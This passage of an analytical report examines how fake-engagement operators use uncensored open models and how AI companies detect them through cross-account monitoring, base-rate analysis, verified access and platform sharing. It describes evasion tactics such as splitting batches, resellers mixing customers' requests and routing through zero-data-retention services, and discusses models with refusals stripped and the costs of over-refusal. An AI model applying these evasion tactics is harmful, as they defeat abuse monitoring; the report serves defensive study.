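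Some operators are known to use these models covertly. The 686 political accounts that Linvill and Warren studied used a version of Dolphin, and CopyCop may have too. Dolphin models also power 499 (30%) of the applications in the 10a Labs survey. Hobbyists, hackers and propagandists therefore use the same free models, and Dolphin's popularity can't be used to estimate each group's share of users.

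The absence of spam is therefore weak evidence that operators avoid uncensored models, but better evidence that fake engagement isn't what drives people to make them. If refusals were a serious nuisance to sellers of likes and comments, somebody would probably advertise a model as a solution, as people do for erotica and hacking.

### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face doesn't forbid removing a model's refusals. Its content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or produce malicious code. It also bans deceptive content, including scams and "inauthentic behavior", as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported in 2025. A model advertised for running fake accounts would presumably break that rule, but a general uncensored model that is good at running them probably wouldn't.

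Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and uploaders can complain about a decision, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The company can also moderate models case by case when they don't clearly fall into a banned category. It also has rules against fake engagement, and ConductAtlas quotes a ban on exchanging rewards for likes.

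Enforcement seems to depend heavily on how uploaders describe their models. In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated it was for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another altered GLM-5.3, which the account claimed refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts continued to advertise models for attacks. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

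Lin and colleagues had earlier found that Hugging Face acted mainly on users' reports. Only 16.5% of the models in their study carried the site's label for sensitive content, which doesn't stop anyone from downloading a model. Similarly, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that models for making sexual images of real people were still available more than a week after 404 Media had exposed them.

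Under its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy, GitHub also considers a project's marketing, along with its settings, documentation and links. Considering marketing is sensible for a tool with many uses, because the name may be the only clear evidence of its purpose. But an uploader can satisfy a rule about names by choosing a blander name. If Hugging Face removed only models with aggressive labels, a count of tags would fall even if people could still download most of the same models.

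### What a takedown would remove

If Hugging Face decided to remove uncensored models, it could start with the busiest accounts. The 10a Labs survey contains 12,182 models, not counting the harmful datasets. One prolific maker published 192 original models, which other people had repackaged about 1,800 times. The three largest repackagers published 4,205 copies in total (2,905, 936 and 364).

| Accounts removed | Models removed | Share of all models | What would remain |
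|---|---|---|---|
| One prolific maker | 192 originals | 1.6% | About 1,800 copies of those same models |
| Three largest repackagers | 4,205 copies | 35% | 3,959 copies by others, and the originals |

Removing the maker would achieve almost nothing for the models already in circulation, though it would stop that account from publishing new ones. Removing the repackagers looks much more effective, because it would delete over half of all copies. But the popular models would mostly survive. If the deleted copies were scattered at random, a model with two copies would lose both of them about 27% of the time:

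0.515² ≈ 0.27

The prolific maker's models have about nine copies each. If copies were lost independently, the chance of losing all nine would be 0.3%. The real chance would be higher, since one repackager may have made several copies of the same model. Even if all nine were lost, the original would still be online, and somebody else could compress it again.

Such a purge would also affect ordinary users. The third-largest repackager has converted more than 26,000 models, so closing its account would delete over 25,000 that the survey doesn't count as uncensored. The second-largest has already disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs says copies of those models remain elsewhere but doesn't report how many.

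Lin and colleagues found 3,826 (33%) of the uncensored Hugging Face models in their study on at least one of five other websites. Those copies would remain available if Hugging Face deleted the models, as would any on people's own computers. People also re-upload deleted models. 404 Media found that after Civitai, a website for image models, removed models of real people, users uploaded them to Hugging Face.

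Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, makes a more modest case for takedowns. He accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but told Stokel-Walker that offering the modified models to everyone is a different matter. The growth in applications gives this argument some support, because it followed easier installation rather than the number of models. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. Removing a model from the most convenient place might therefore discourage casual users more than deleting hundreds of obscure copies would.

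Takedowns do little to stop a fake engagement operator who has already installed a model, because the copy stays on the operator's machine and can be used for years. They could still make things harder for newcomers and delay access to stronger models.

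## Deciding what a model should refuse

OpenAI and Anthropic both ban fake engagement, but their models have to answer each request before anybody has posted the text.

### The rules in force

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the more detailed rules. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas. It bans fake personas and accounts that customers create or run "in order to mislead people" about who is behind them, how widely people hold a view, or whether a human is talking. Its examples include fake reviews and astroturfing (passing off organised support as spontaneous). It also bans building or selling tools for such campaigns. Another clause covers content that misrepresents its origin to influence search engines or chatbots, as some underground forum members were trying to do for their brands.

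OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover the subject much more briefly. They ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" but don't define spam or mention fake accounts. OpenAI's rules for particular products and uses are more specific. Users of ChatGPT agent, which can act on websites for them, may not use it for "generating false reviews or testimonials", and OpenAI's page on political campaigning bans fake comments and endorsements. Anthropic's rules for agents also ban click farming and artificial likes or comments.

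OpenAI once had a simpler rule that prohibited tweet and Instagram generators. It clarified the rule in February 2021, according to the change log in its usage policies. A reviewer could apply the rule without knowing anyone's motives, but it presumably also blocked shops that wanted help with captions. In November 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead.

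Besides its usage policies, which are rules for customers, OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how the model itself should behave. The company reorganised the Model Spec around five values in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Under the new text, a model should respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

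In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the spec and found the "red lines", OpenAI's most basic commitments, unchanged. One of these, in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is a promise not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation". The new version also tells the model to ask for clarification where necessary or offer a safer alternative. Most requests for fake engagement are difficult cases, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

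### Six requests

The table applies these rules to six requests. The responses are a judgement based on the rules, and neither company has endorsed them.

| Request | What the text alone reveals | Who might ask honestly | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply to a post about a product | Subject and tone | A customer, a shop, somebody with poor English | Comply |
| Twenty replies in different voices | A wish for variety, perhaps for several apparent speakers | A copywriter choosing a draft, a developer testing a spam filter | Ask what they are for |
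| Biographies of invented customers | The people don't exist | A marketing team, a novelist, a software tester | Comply |
| A program that schedules posts | Timing, and often the number of accounts | Almost any business with a social media page | Comply, but leave out features that disguise who is posting |
| Software that registers accounts in bulk | Often the target website and the checks it has to pass | A company testing its own sign-up page, a school setting up pupils' accounts | Ask who runs the website, and help only with authorised use |
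| Reviews of a real product by people who don't exist | The reviews would be false if published | A developer testing a review filter, a teacher | Refuse text for publication, offer clearly labelled samples |

Asking users their purpose would achieve little in the first case. The owner of the rucksack and the operator of ten thousand accounts would both say they like it, and the honest user would wonder why a chatbot was questioning them. One comment could also do very little harm.

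The request for twenty replies is the hardest to judge. Operators do order text this way, as the Fish Food user did with seven tweets and the Kenyan marketer with batches of 50. But a copywriter who wants to choose the best of twenty drafts would make nearly the same request. Asking what the replies are for is useful because an honest answer changes what the model should write. The copywriter needs twenty versions in one brand's voice, while the developer needs realistic fakes with labels. If the user says each reply will go on a different account, the model should refuse.

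An operator can lie or ask for the replies one at a time. At the GPT-6 Luna prices used earlier, with 500 input tokens per request, twenty separate requests cost $0.0016 and a single batch costs $0.00065, so splitting up the batch to avoid suspicion costs the operator about a tenth of a cent more.

Clarifying questions from the model cause more trouble when software runs unattended. A program that posts whatever the model returns might publish "What will you use these for?" under somebody's holiday photograph, which would reveal that the account is automated as surely as a refusal would. Questions can also break legitimate software, such as a program that drafts twenty captions overnight for an employee to check in the morning. A model that asks too often would be useless to customers who run programs like this.

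Requests for invented biographies are easier to decide. Marketing teams routinely invent typical customers to help them think about who they are selling to, and Anthropic objects to fake personas only when their purpose is to mislead. A model has more reason to ask what the biographies are for if the user also wants account names, profile pictures and months of backdated small talk, although a game designer might want all of those too.

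A posting scheduler is ordinary business software. The model can write one that publishes through a platform's official interface and decline to add anything whose only use is to make related accounts look unrelated. Partial help like this is more useful for code than for comments, because a program has separate features, some of which have few honest uses.

The purpose of a bulk registration request is clearer than that of the other requests, because the code usually has to name a website and handle its sign-up checks. Anthropic forbids customers to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms" and bans tools for creating sockpuppets, which are fake accounts controlled by one person. People testing their own website can switch off its checks, so a model can reasonably refuse a request to defeat them. But a strict rule could hinder researchers such as the Riga team, who registered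 fake accounts to test how well platforms removed them.

Of the six requests, only the one for reviews describes a deception in its wording. Both companies name fake reviews in their rules. A model can still offer a useful alternative, such as a polite email asking real customers for reviews. But the user can turn this request into the first one in the table just by leaving out that the reviewers are imaginary.

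### The cost of refusing too much

When OpenAI introduced the Model Spec in 2024, it gave the example of a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods to look out for. The ideal response lists some, and the response to avoid is "I can't help with that." A thief could ask the same question but would gain little from an answer that helps the shop.

A simple inequality shows when refusing is worthwhile. Let p be the share of requests that come from abusers, H the harm that one successful abusive request causes, C the cost of wrongly refusing an honest person, and d the share of refused abusers who get the same text elsewhere. Refusing everybody does more good than harm if

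p × H × (1 − d) > (1 − p) × C

Suppose that 2% of requests for a single product comment come from fake networks. If none of those networks could get the text elsewhere, refusing is worthwhile only when one fake comment does more than 49 times as much harm as one wrongful refusal. If 90% could, the threshold rises to 490 times. Now suppose that 80% of requests for reviews by imaginary people are abusive. Even if 90% of the abusers go elsewhere, refusing is worthwhile once one abusive review does more than 2.5 times as much harm as one wrongful refusal.

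Nobody knows the real percentages, but rough estimates are enough for the comparison. Displacement also matters more for some rules than for others, because a rule that hardly affects honest people can be worth having even if most abusers get around it.

The 2025 tests of uncensored and ordinary models by Lin and colleagues and by Sokhansanj used requests chosen to provoke refusals, so they don't show how often models wrongly refuse everyday requests. Some of the refusals they recorded were arguably wrong, though, since Sokhansanj's "unsafe" requests included one for a poem about Tibet or Taiwan.

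*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's test suite for measuring how well models follow its Model Spec. The Spec covers many subjects, including factual accuracy, conflicting instructions and style, so an overall score wouldn't show how often a model refuses an honest marketer's request.

A test for wrongful refusals could use requests from real shops and agencies, after people have checked that each one is legitimate. The test would need to be fairly large, because a model that refused none of 300 legitimate requests could still have a true wrongful refusal rate of about 1%, or 10,000 in a million. It should also count unnecessary questions and watered-down answers, because a model could otherwise improve its score by repeatedly asking for clarification instead of refusing.

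### Whether refusals drive lawful users to uncensored models

People who make uncensored models often argue that mainstream companies create demand for these models by refusing too much. This is partly true, since safeguards led both Hugging Face's staff and the middleman serving life-science researchers to move to other models, though neither moved to an uncensored one.

The largest visible group of lawful users wants sexual role-play, and models refuse many of them because the provider's rules ban it. Anthropic, for example, bans sexually explicit content, including "erotic chats", even when the characters are consenting adults. Claude would be following that rule if it declined, so a more accurate filter would decline just as often. A company could win these users back only by changing what it allows.

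The growth in applications that use uncensored models also doesn't show that refusals push legitimate users toward them, because easier installation may explain the growth. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that some people with legitimate work leave a particular model because it blocks them. It doesn't show how many of them switch to an uncensored model, or how many would return if mainstream models refused less.

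A better test would be to track users when a company relaxes one rule. For example, if a major chatbot began to allow adult fiction and activity on role-play sites that run on uncensored models soon fell, that would suggest refusals are a major cause of the demand.

### How verified access works

Verified access is meant to reduce wrongful refusals without removing a safeguard for everybody. It makes most sense where a filter blocks more than the rules forbid. Anthropic acknowledges that this happens, saying that being blocked "does not by itself indicate a violation". Its policy permits security research on a system if the owner has authorised it, but a filter can't determine from a request for attack code whether the owner has agreed.

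A customer first applies to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for security work or to a similar programme for the life sciences, each with its own eligibility criteria. The security policy indicates that legitimate work includes testing systems the applicant owns or has permission to test, and taking part in bug bounties, in which companies invite outsiders to find flaws in their systems.

OpenAI also restricts a cybersecurity model to approved customers. When it considers exceptions to its usage policies, it looks at the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards around that use and the partner's commitment to comply. It could therefore turn down a well-known security company if it considers the proposed use too risky.

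Once approved, an Anthropic customer gets adjusted safeguards in the relevant field, so the model may help with work that its filters would normally block. The usage policy still applies and still forbids breaking into a stranger's network. OpenAI's policy exceptions likewise cover only the "approved partner, use, and conditions". A hospital security team with access to a stronger hacking model would still not have permission to send spam.

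A company that grants access can later withdraw it. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the customer, slow or limit their use, or suspend or close the account. OpenAI reserves similar powers and lets customers appeal. How well this works depends on monitoring, because someone who buys a resold account can do what the original applicant promised not to do.

### Would it suit bulk messaging?

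Verified access works in security because there is a broad filter to relax for customers who prove who they are. Marketing has no such filter, since mainstream models already write product comments for everyone. If a company let anyone request a few comments but required proof of identity from customers who wanted thousands, it would be taking bulk requests away from its honest customers and then making them apply to get that access back.

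An identity check also doesn't establish whether a customer's intended use is legitimate. Doublespeed, which has a famous investor, would probably pass one, and so might the French advertising agency that Anthropic caught running fake news sites. In security work, a customer can prove permission to test a system with a contract or a bug bounty invitation. No equivalent document can show that a thousand enthusiastic comments will come from a thousand people who mean them.

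The AI company could instead check the accounts that will post the text. A retailer might link its official pages on several platforms, and the model could then write any number of messages for them. This would suit customer service and advertising under a brand's own name. It would be much less convenient for freelancers, agencies with changing clients and people who paste the text somewhere else. The company also couldn't stop a customer from copying approved messages to fake accounts.

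A limit on volume would be easy to avoid unless the company could link a customer's accounts. Suppose each unverified account were limited to 10,000 replies a month. An operator who wanted 30,000 a month would need three accounts, and the phone verifications would cost $0.78 in total at the average American price.

Middlemen are a more promising target. Since November 2026, OpenAI has required services that give third parties direct access to its models to get prior approval. An application that uses a model for one of its features doesn't automatically need approval. Criminal wrapper services are unlikely to apply, but the rule gives OpenAI grounds to cut them off without showing what their customers were writing. The rule wouldn't apply to a marketer who writes the comments personally.

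Verified access could also help the small group of people who study fake engagement, whom stricter rules would hurt. A university testing a review filter may need thousands of fake reviews, and a platform may need software that tries to register accounts on its own website. Both can describe their projects and name the systems they are testing, as a security researcher can. Verified access would be useful only if models refused this work often enough for researchers to bother applying.

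### What a refusal can achieve

Refusals work best against people who reveal what they are doing, such as the scam-centre workers who gave their occupation as "scammer". Refusing after such a remark inconveniences few honest people. The user may rephrase the request or go elsewhere, but either takes some time, and someone running an unattended program may have to rewrite it.

A model might also use information from earlier in a conversation. The revised Model Spec now covers how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want, Newsroom America reports. So if a user says on Monday that they run a bot network and asks on Tuesday for twenty cheerful comments, the model may respond differently than it would to a stranger. But the model has no such history when software sends every request separately, as AkiraBot did for each website.

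OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version of the Spec that a model running inside another company's application "has no way of knowing" whether a separate user exists, or how its answers relate to what such a user sees. It also warned that a model's behaviour alone can't prevent every risk.

A network that OpenAI called "Uncle Spam" illustrates the problem. Its operators, based in China, had ChatGPT write comments for and against American tariffs and asked when to post them for the largest audience. Either opinion is ordinary, and any social media manager might ask about timing. The suspicious fact was that the same people were writing for both sides, and OpenAI started looking into them after a lead from Meta.

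## Detecting coordinated abuse when each request looks ordinary

AI companies can catch some networks by comparing requests across accounts. In a case Anthropic published in December 2024, many Claude accounts had asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though none of the conversations broke a rule. Staff investigated, concluded that somebody was running the accounts together to produce spam, and banned them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the case and the detection tool, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

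### How Clio groups conversations

Clio sorts conversations by what people want from the model, and nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for. It works in five steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details.
2. A program turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. An algorithm called k-means groups nearby summaries. It assigns each summary to the nearest of several provisional centres, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats this until the groups settle.
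4. Another model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without personal details.
5. Staff browse the groups on a map, which they can colour by size, growth or the scores of safety filters.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any description that still contains private information. Anthropic skips both precautions in safety investigations, and the results can be traced to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see those results.

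Clio compares the meaning of requests, so it detected several networks whose wording varied too much for simple text matching. It also found accounts that resold access to Claude, and a group that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually ban an account for a single explicit conversation, but it banned these because somebody was coordinating them.

Processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost about $49 in 2024, so a company could examine a million for less than $500. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing, but this only shows that it can sort conversations by topic. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove the absence of abuse or determine what a user intends, and that it will miss anything rare. Anthropic therefore treats a suspicious group as a reason to investigate,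 not to ban accounts automatically.

### Signals that link accounts

Much of what AI companies have published since then about monitoring across accounts concerns distillation, which harms the companies themselves. For example, *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) describes a distillation campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that Google reported. The main signals of distillation are also relevant to fake engagement, but honest customers can produce all of them.

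| Signal | What the company compares | Honest customers who may look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Shared templates | Instructions and output formats | Colleagues at an agency, people who copied a popular prompt |
| Volume and timing | Bursts of requests, traffic spread evenly over accounts | Businesses with overnight jobs, students before a deadline |
| Linked registration or payment | Cards, internet connections, sign-up dates | Families, universities, companies |
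| Output matched to public posts | The model's text and posts on social media | A brand's official pages, a freelancer's clients |

Anthropic's example of a shared template is a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anyone might write such a prompt once, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Fake engagement has its own templates, such as the Kenyan marketer's batches of exactly 50 tweets. After banning that marketer, Anthropic built a detector for the operation's "behavioral signature". It did the same for the producer of fake Bengali news, whom it expected to return.

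Synchronised traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods across accounts helped to reveal DeepSeek's alleged distillation campaign. They suggested to Anthropic that somebody was spreading one workload over many accounts. Timing can also expose a network to outside observers. In September 2025 the French agency's supposedly independent news sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another.

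Volume is a weaker signal for fake comments than for distillation, because one AI account can generate the text for 1,000 fake profiles. In that case, the AI company sees one busy customer, who may look like a marketing agency, rather than a group of accounts. The coordination is visible on the social media platform, where the operator presents the 1,000 profiles as unrelated people.

Matching the model's output to public posts addresses this problem most directly, because it can show who posted the text, which the request does not. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described an investigation that began with AI-generated posts. OpenAI found the text on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram, some of it on accounts under the name of a supposed research institute and some on accounts that posed as ordinary users and mostly shared the institute's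 articles. One ChatGPT user had also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels, which connected those channels to the operation.

This method works best for long, distinctive text in public places. It can't find private messages the AI company can't access, and a remark such as "great photo" will match comments by thousands of real people. Even a good match doesn't prove deception, since a shop may openly post exactly what ChatGPT wrote for it.

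### Honest users also act together

Khilar examined what a company could learn from requests alone if operators had hidden every payment, device and internet link between their accounts. The study added 50 accounts working together on distillation to real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The best detectors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of the weeks set aside for the final test, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. In earlier tests, monitors that examined one account at a time caught essentially none.

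Harmless coordination was the main obstacle. Students with the same homework ask similar questions, and a company's software sends the same template from several accounts. A campaign stands out only if it is more unusual than the most unusual group of honest users that week. When Khilar simulated honest customers using several accounts to test a model on a set of maths problems, the detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation.

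Khilar also derives a limit on detection. Suppose that an honest group indistinguishable from the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and that the company accepts false alarms in at most a share α of weeks. No detector that relies on requests alone can then catch the campaign in more than this share of weeks:

α ÷ π

If such an honest group appears in one week out of five and the company accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the limit is 0.01 ÷ 0.20, or 5%. A better algorithm can't raise this limit, so the company needs another kind of evidence that differs between the two groups.

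Detection was also much easier in the experiments than it would be in real monitoring. The 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of those monitored, but would be only 0.05% of a service with 100,000 accounts. When the share was 2.5% or lower, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable enough to use. Combining requests with other evidence worked better. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts, as payment records might, comparing requests recovered 96% to 100% of all its accounts. That test assumed that the company knew the campaign's size and could choose its threshold in hindsight.

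Khilar found that distillation campaigns that escaped every detector kept at most 42% of the benefit of a detectable one, because their operators had to request less of what they wanted. This finding is encouraging, but it probably doesn't apply to fake engagement, because people running comment networks want text that is already ordinary.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that compares accounts as requests arrive. It gives every request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests from different accounts, a language model reads them together to determine whether they belong to one attack. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

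The researchers hid simulated hacking campaigns among harmless conversations. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
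| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Comparing accounts clearly helped, but both monitors did worse when attacks were rarer, and real abuse may be even rarer. Interrupting 1.5% of harmless conversations, or 15,000 in every million, would also be a lot for a popular service.

Fake engagement poses a further problem for this design. A fragment of a hacking attack usually looks slightly suspicious, and the monitor adds up these small signals. A friendly comment about a rucksack should score close to zero, and so should the total for ten thousand such comments. To catch a comment network, the monitor would have to count something else, such as how many accounts share a payment card.

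### An illustrative base rate

Rare abuse causes the same problem for AI companies as rare bots do for detectors on social media. Suppose a company has 100 million accounts and 1 in 1,000 is abusive. It then has 100,000 abusive accounts and 99.9 million honest ones. These figures are illustrative, since no AI company has published the real share.

A detector with 95% recall flags 95% of the abusers. If it also flags 1% of honest accounts, the totals are:

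- Abusers flagged: 100,000 × 0.95 = 95,000
- Honest accounts flagged: 99,900,000 × 0.01 = 999,000

Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are abusive, is 95,000 ÷ 1,094,000, or about 9%. If the company banned every flagged account, it would ban more than ten honest customers for each abuser.

Now suppose that the company acts only when a second signal of the same quality also flags the account. If the two signals are independent, the totals become:

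- Abusers flagged by both: 95,000 × 0.95 = 90,250
- Honest accounts flagged by both: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

With two signals, precision rises to about 90%. The company misses 4,750 more abusers but flags almost a million fewer honest people. Reviewing the flagged accounts also becomes manageable. If each takes ten minutes to check, the work would occupy nine or ten full-time reviewers for a year, compared with about 100 for the single detector.

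The improvement depends heavily on independence. An advertising agency may use the same template for all its staff and pay for their accounts with one card, so a detector for templates and a detector for shared cards would both flag it. If ρ is the correlation between the two signals among honest accounts, the second signal also flags this share of the honest accounts wrongly flagged by the first:

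0.01 + 0.99ρ

The number of abusers caught is fixed at 90,250 in every row of the table except the last, where the second signal is a copy of the first and catches the same 95,000 abusers.

| Correlation among honest accounts | Wrongly flagged accounts that the second signal also flags | Honest accounts flagged by both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9,990 | 90% |
| 0.09 | 10% | 99,900 | 47% |
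| 0.49 | 50% | 499,500 | 15% |
| 1 | 100% | 999,000 | 9% |

Even a correlation of 0.09 cuts precision almost in half, so a company should choose signals that go wrong for different reasons. Shared templates and shared payment cards both flag people who work together. Either would be better paired with evidence that the text appeared on profiles posing as strangers, because an honest agency has much less reason to use such profiles.

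### Sharing findings with platforms

That evidence is usually on another company's service. A social media platform may see forty profiles praising the same rucksack, while an AI company sees one customer requesting forty comments. Either observation could be innocent by itself, but an innocent explanation becomes much less likely if the two companies compare records and find that the comments are the same.

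Some of this exchange already happens, as with the tips about Uncle Spam and the Kenyan marketer. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep jobs under false identities. Anthropic found many of their accounts through public reporting and then identified more with information that partners shared privately.

Anthropic also shares its findings. It published a sample of the French agency's sites and the accounts paired with them, along with a technical identifier that tied the network together. In the dating-app case, it told Apple and Google that the apps hid some of their features during app store review, information that only those two companies could use. It also told other AI companies how the studio had used their models. For distillation, it shares indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities.

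Companies can share account names, web addresses and copies of public posts without handing over private conversations. But sharing can also spread mistakes. If an AI company wrongly identifies a small agency as a bot network, the agency may lose its social media pages as well as its access to the model. A platform should therefore treat a tip as a reason to investigate, as Anthropic does with Clio's groups.

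Outsiders can't easily judge how well the exchange works because Anthropic's reports generally list what the company shared but not how many accounts the platforms then removed, or how quickly. A short follow-up with those numbers would show whether the information was useful.

### Users hidden behind a customer

All these methods become less reliable when one account carries requests from many people. For example, a legitimate business may build a writing app on OpenAI's models and send every user's requests through its own account. If a few of those users run fake profiles, their requests are mixed with everyone else's.

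OpenAI uses safety identifiers, which are codes that a business attaches to each user's requests. The business can make the code by scrambling a username or email address, so OpenAI can recognise repeated activity without learning the person's name. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that the company can block a single identifier from its GPT-5 models after a clear violation. The business must then stop the person from opening another account, and the whole business can lose access after repeated violations. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that Vercel, which passes customers' requests to several AI providers, also lets customers attach such codes for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

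OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the codes but doesn't require them. Honest businesses have a good reason to use them anyway. OpenAI warns that its cybersecurity safeguards can temporarily cut off a whole organisation over one user's suspicious activity if the organisation doesn't supply codes. A criminal wrapper service has little to gain by helping OpenAI identify its customers. It could leave the codes out or invent new ones, so they are much more useful for protecting honest apps than for exposing dishonest ones.

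Resellers can also deliberately mix requests from different customers. Anthropic describes one that managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and combined distillation with unrelated requests to make the distillation harder to detect. In another case, an account that looked like one user served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Its operators logged in through connections that a banned account farm had also used.

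Khilar points out that monitoring may be unable to detect a campaign that passes on real people's requests, because each request is genuine. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a reseller's accounts and act against all the accounts together. If it banned them one at a time, the reseller could keep replacing them.

Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the AI company doesn't keep their conversations. A hospital or law firm may need one to protect confidential records. But the company then can't review those conversations later, and Tamkin and colleagues excluded such customers from Clio. The middleman that served life-science researchers exploited this gap by sending requests through a service with zero data retention. The middleman's customers continued to reach Claude through partners with the same arrangement after Anthropic banned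 its accounts.

A company can still check each request as it arrives. This may be enough for dangerous biology, where a single request can be alarming, but it helps little with fake comments. If the company kept only payment records and daily totals, it could do some monitoring without storing what anyone wrote, but it couldn't group conversations by meaning.

### Wrongful bans and appeals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many of those bans it reverses on appeal. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and, in an August update, 690,000 for the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The campaign website No AI Lockout quotes Anthropic's figures for the second half of 2025.

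| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

In the last period, Anthropic reversed about 0.12% of its bans. At least that share were mistakes, since some wrongly banned people don't appeal and some justified appeals may fail. If half of the wrongly banned customers appealed and Anthropic recognised half of those mistakes, the number of wrongful bans would be 6,800, or about 0.5% of all bans. The error rate for honest customers is harder to estimate, because banning a reseller's thousands of fake accounts raises the total number of bans without adding any mistakes.

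A better estimate of the share of bans that were mistaken would come from having people who weren't involved in the original decisions review 1,000 randomly chosen bans. They should look separately at bans for coordinated activity, where innocent colleagues are most likely to resemble a network. Clio helped Anthropic discover that its automatic filters were wrongly flagging job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

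Wrongful bans can also affect people who never used the account in question. *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*, a post on the programming site DEV, discusses reports of whole companies losing access to Claude. A network ban carries the same risk because it penalizes accounts for their connections. OpenAI's safety identifiers limit the damage to one user, but the company says it can't currently unblock an identifier, so a mistake could be hard to undo.

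### The cost to privacy

To find a few coordinated accounts, a company has to analyse the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong. Clio reduces how much staff have to read, but its privacy protections depend on what Anthropic is using it for. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that the research version gives employees no access to raw conversations and never analyses a particular person's behaviour. A safety investigation may require staff to read raw conversations and examine what a particular person has done.

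The research version may also be less private than it seems. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports tests on a local copy in which planted conversations made the published summaries reveal invented patients' medical histories in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters. A later outside audit identified no users, but Annamalai and colleagues argue that it didn't cover attackers who can plant conversations.

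Privacy and accuracy can also conflict. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups study Claude's use through the same tool. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) reports that badly worded questions could put conversations in misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. Such errors make the percentages in a usage study less reliable, but in an investigation of suspected spammers they could get someone wrongly banned, so a person needs to read enough of the conversations to check the accusation before a ban.

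### Models that nobody monitors

None of these methods can find an operator who runs an open-weight model at home, and a network that disappears from an AI company's records may have switched to such a model.

Social media platforms can still see the fake profiles and compare many posts from each, a method that worked well for detecting the fox8 botnet. When an AI company bans an operator, it should therefore tell the platforms which profiles were using its model's text, so that they can keep watching those profiles if the operator changes models.

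### Measures of success

The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of success because it can rise when detection improves, when abuse increases, or when a reseller replaces its accounts more often.

A company could report time to detection, meaning how long each network used its model before the ban, and how many posts the network published in that time. The calculation has to include networks that the company missed. Suppose it catches five networks after ten days each, while five others run undetected for 180 days. The average for the networks it caught is ten days, but the average for all ten is 95 days. Brown and colleagues avoid this error by counting the full length of a missed attack as its detection time.

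A company doesn't know which coordinated networks it has missed. To estimate its detection rate, it could hire an outside team to run, say, fifty harmless test networks, with the platforms' agreement, and count how many its investigators find.

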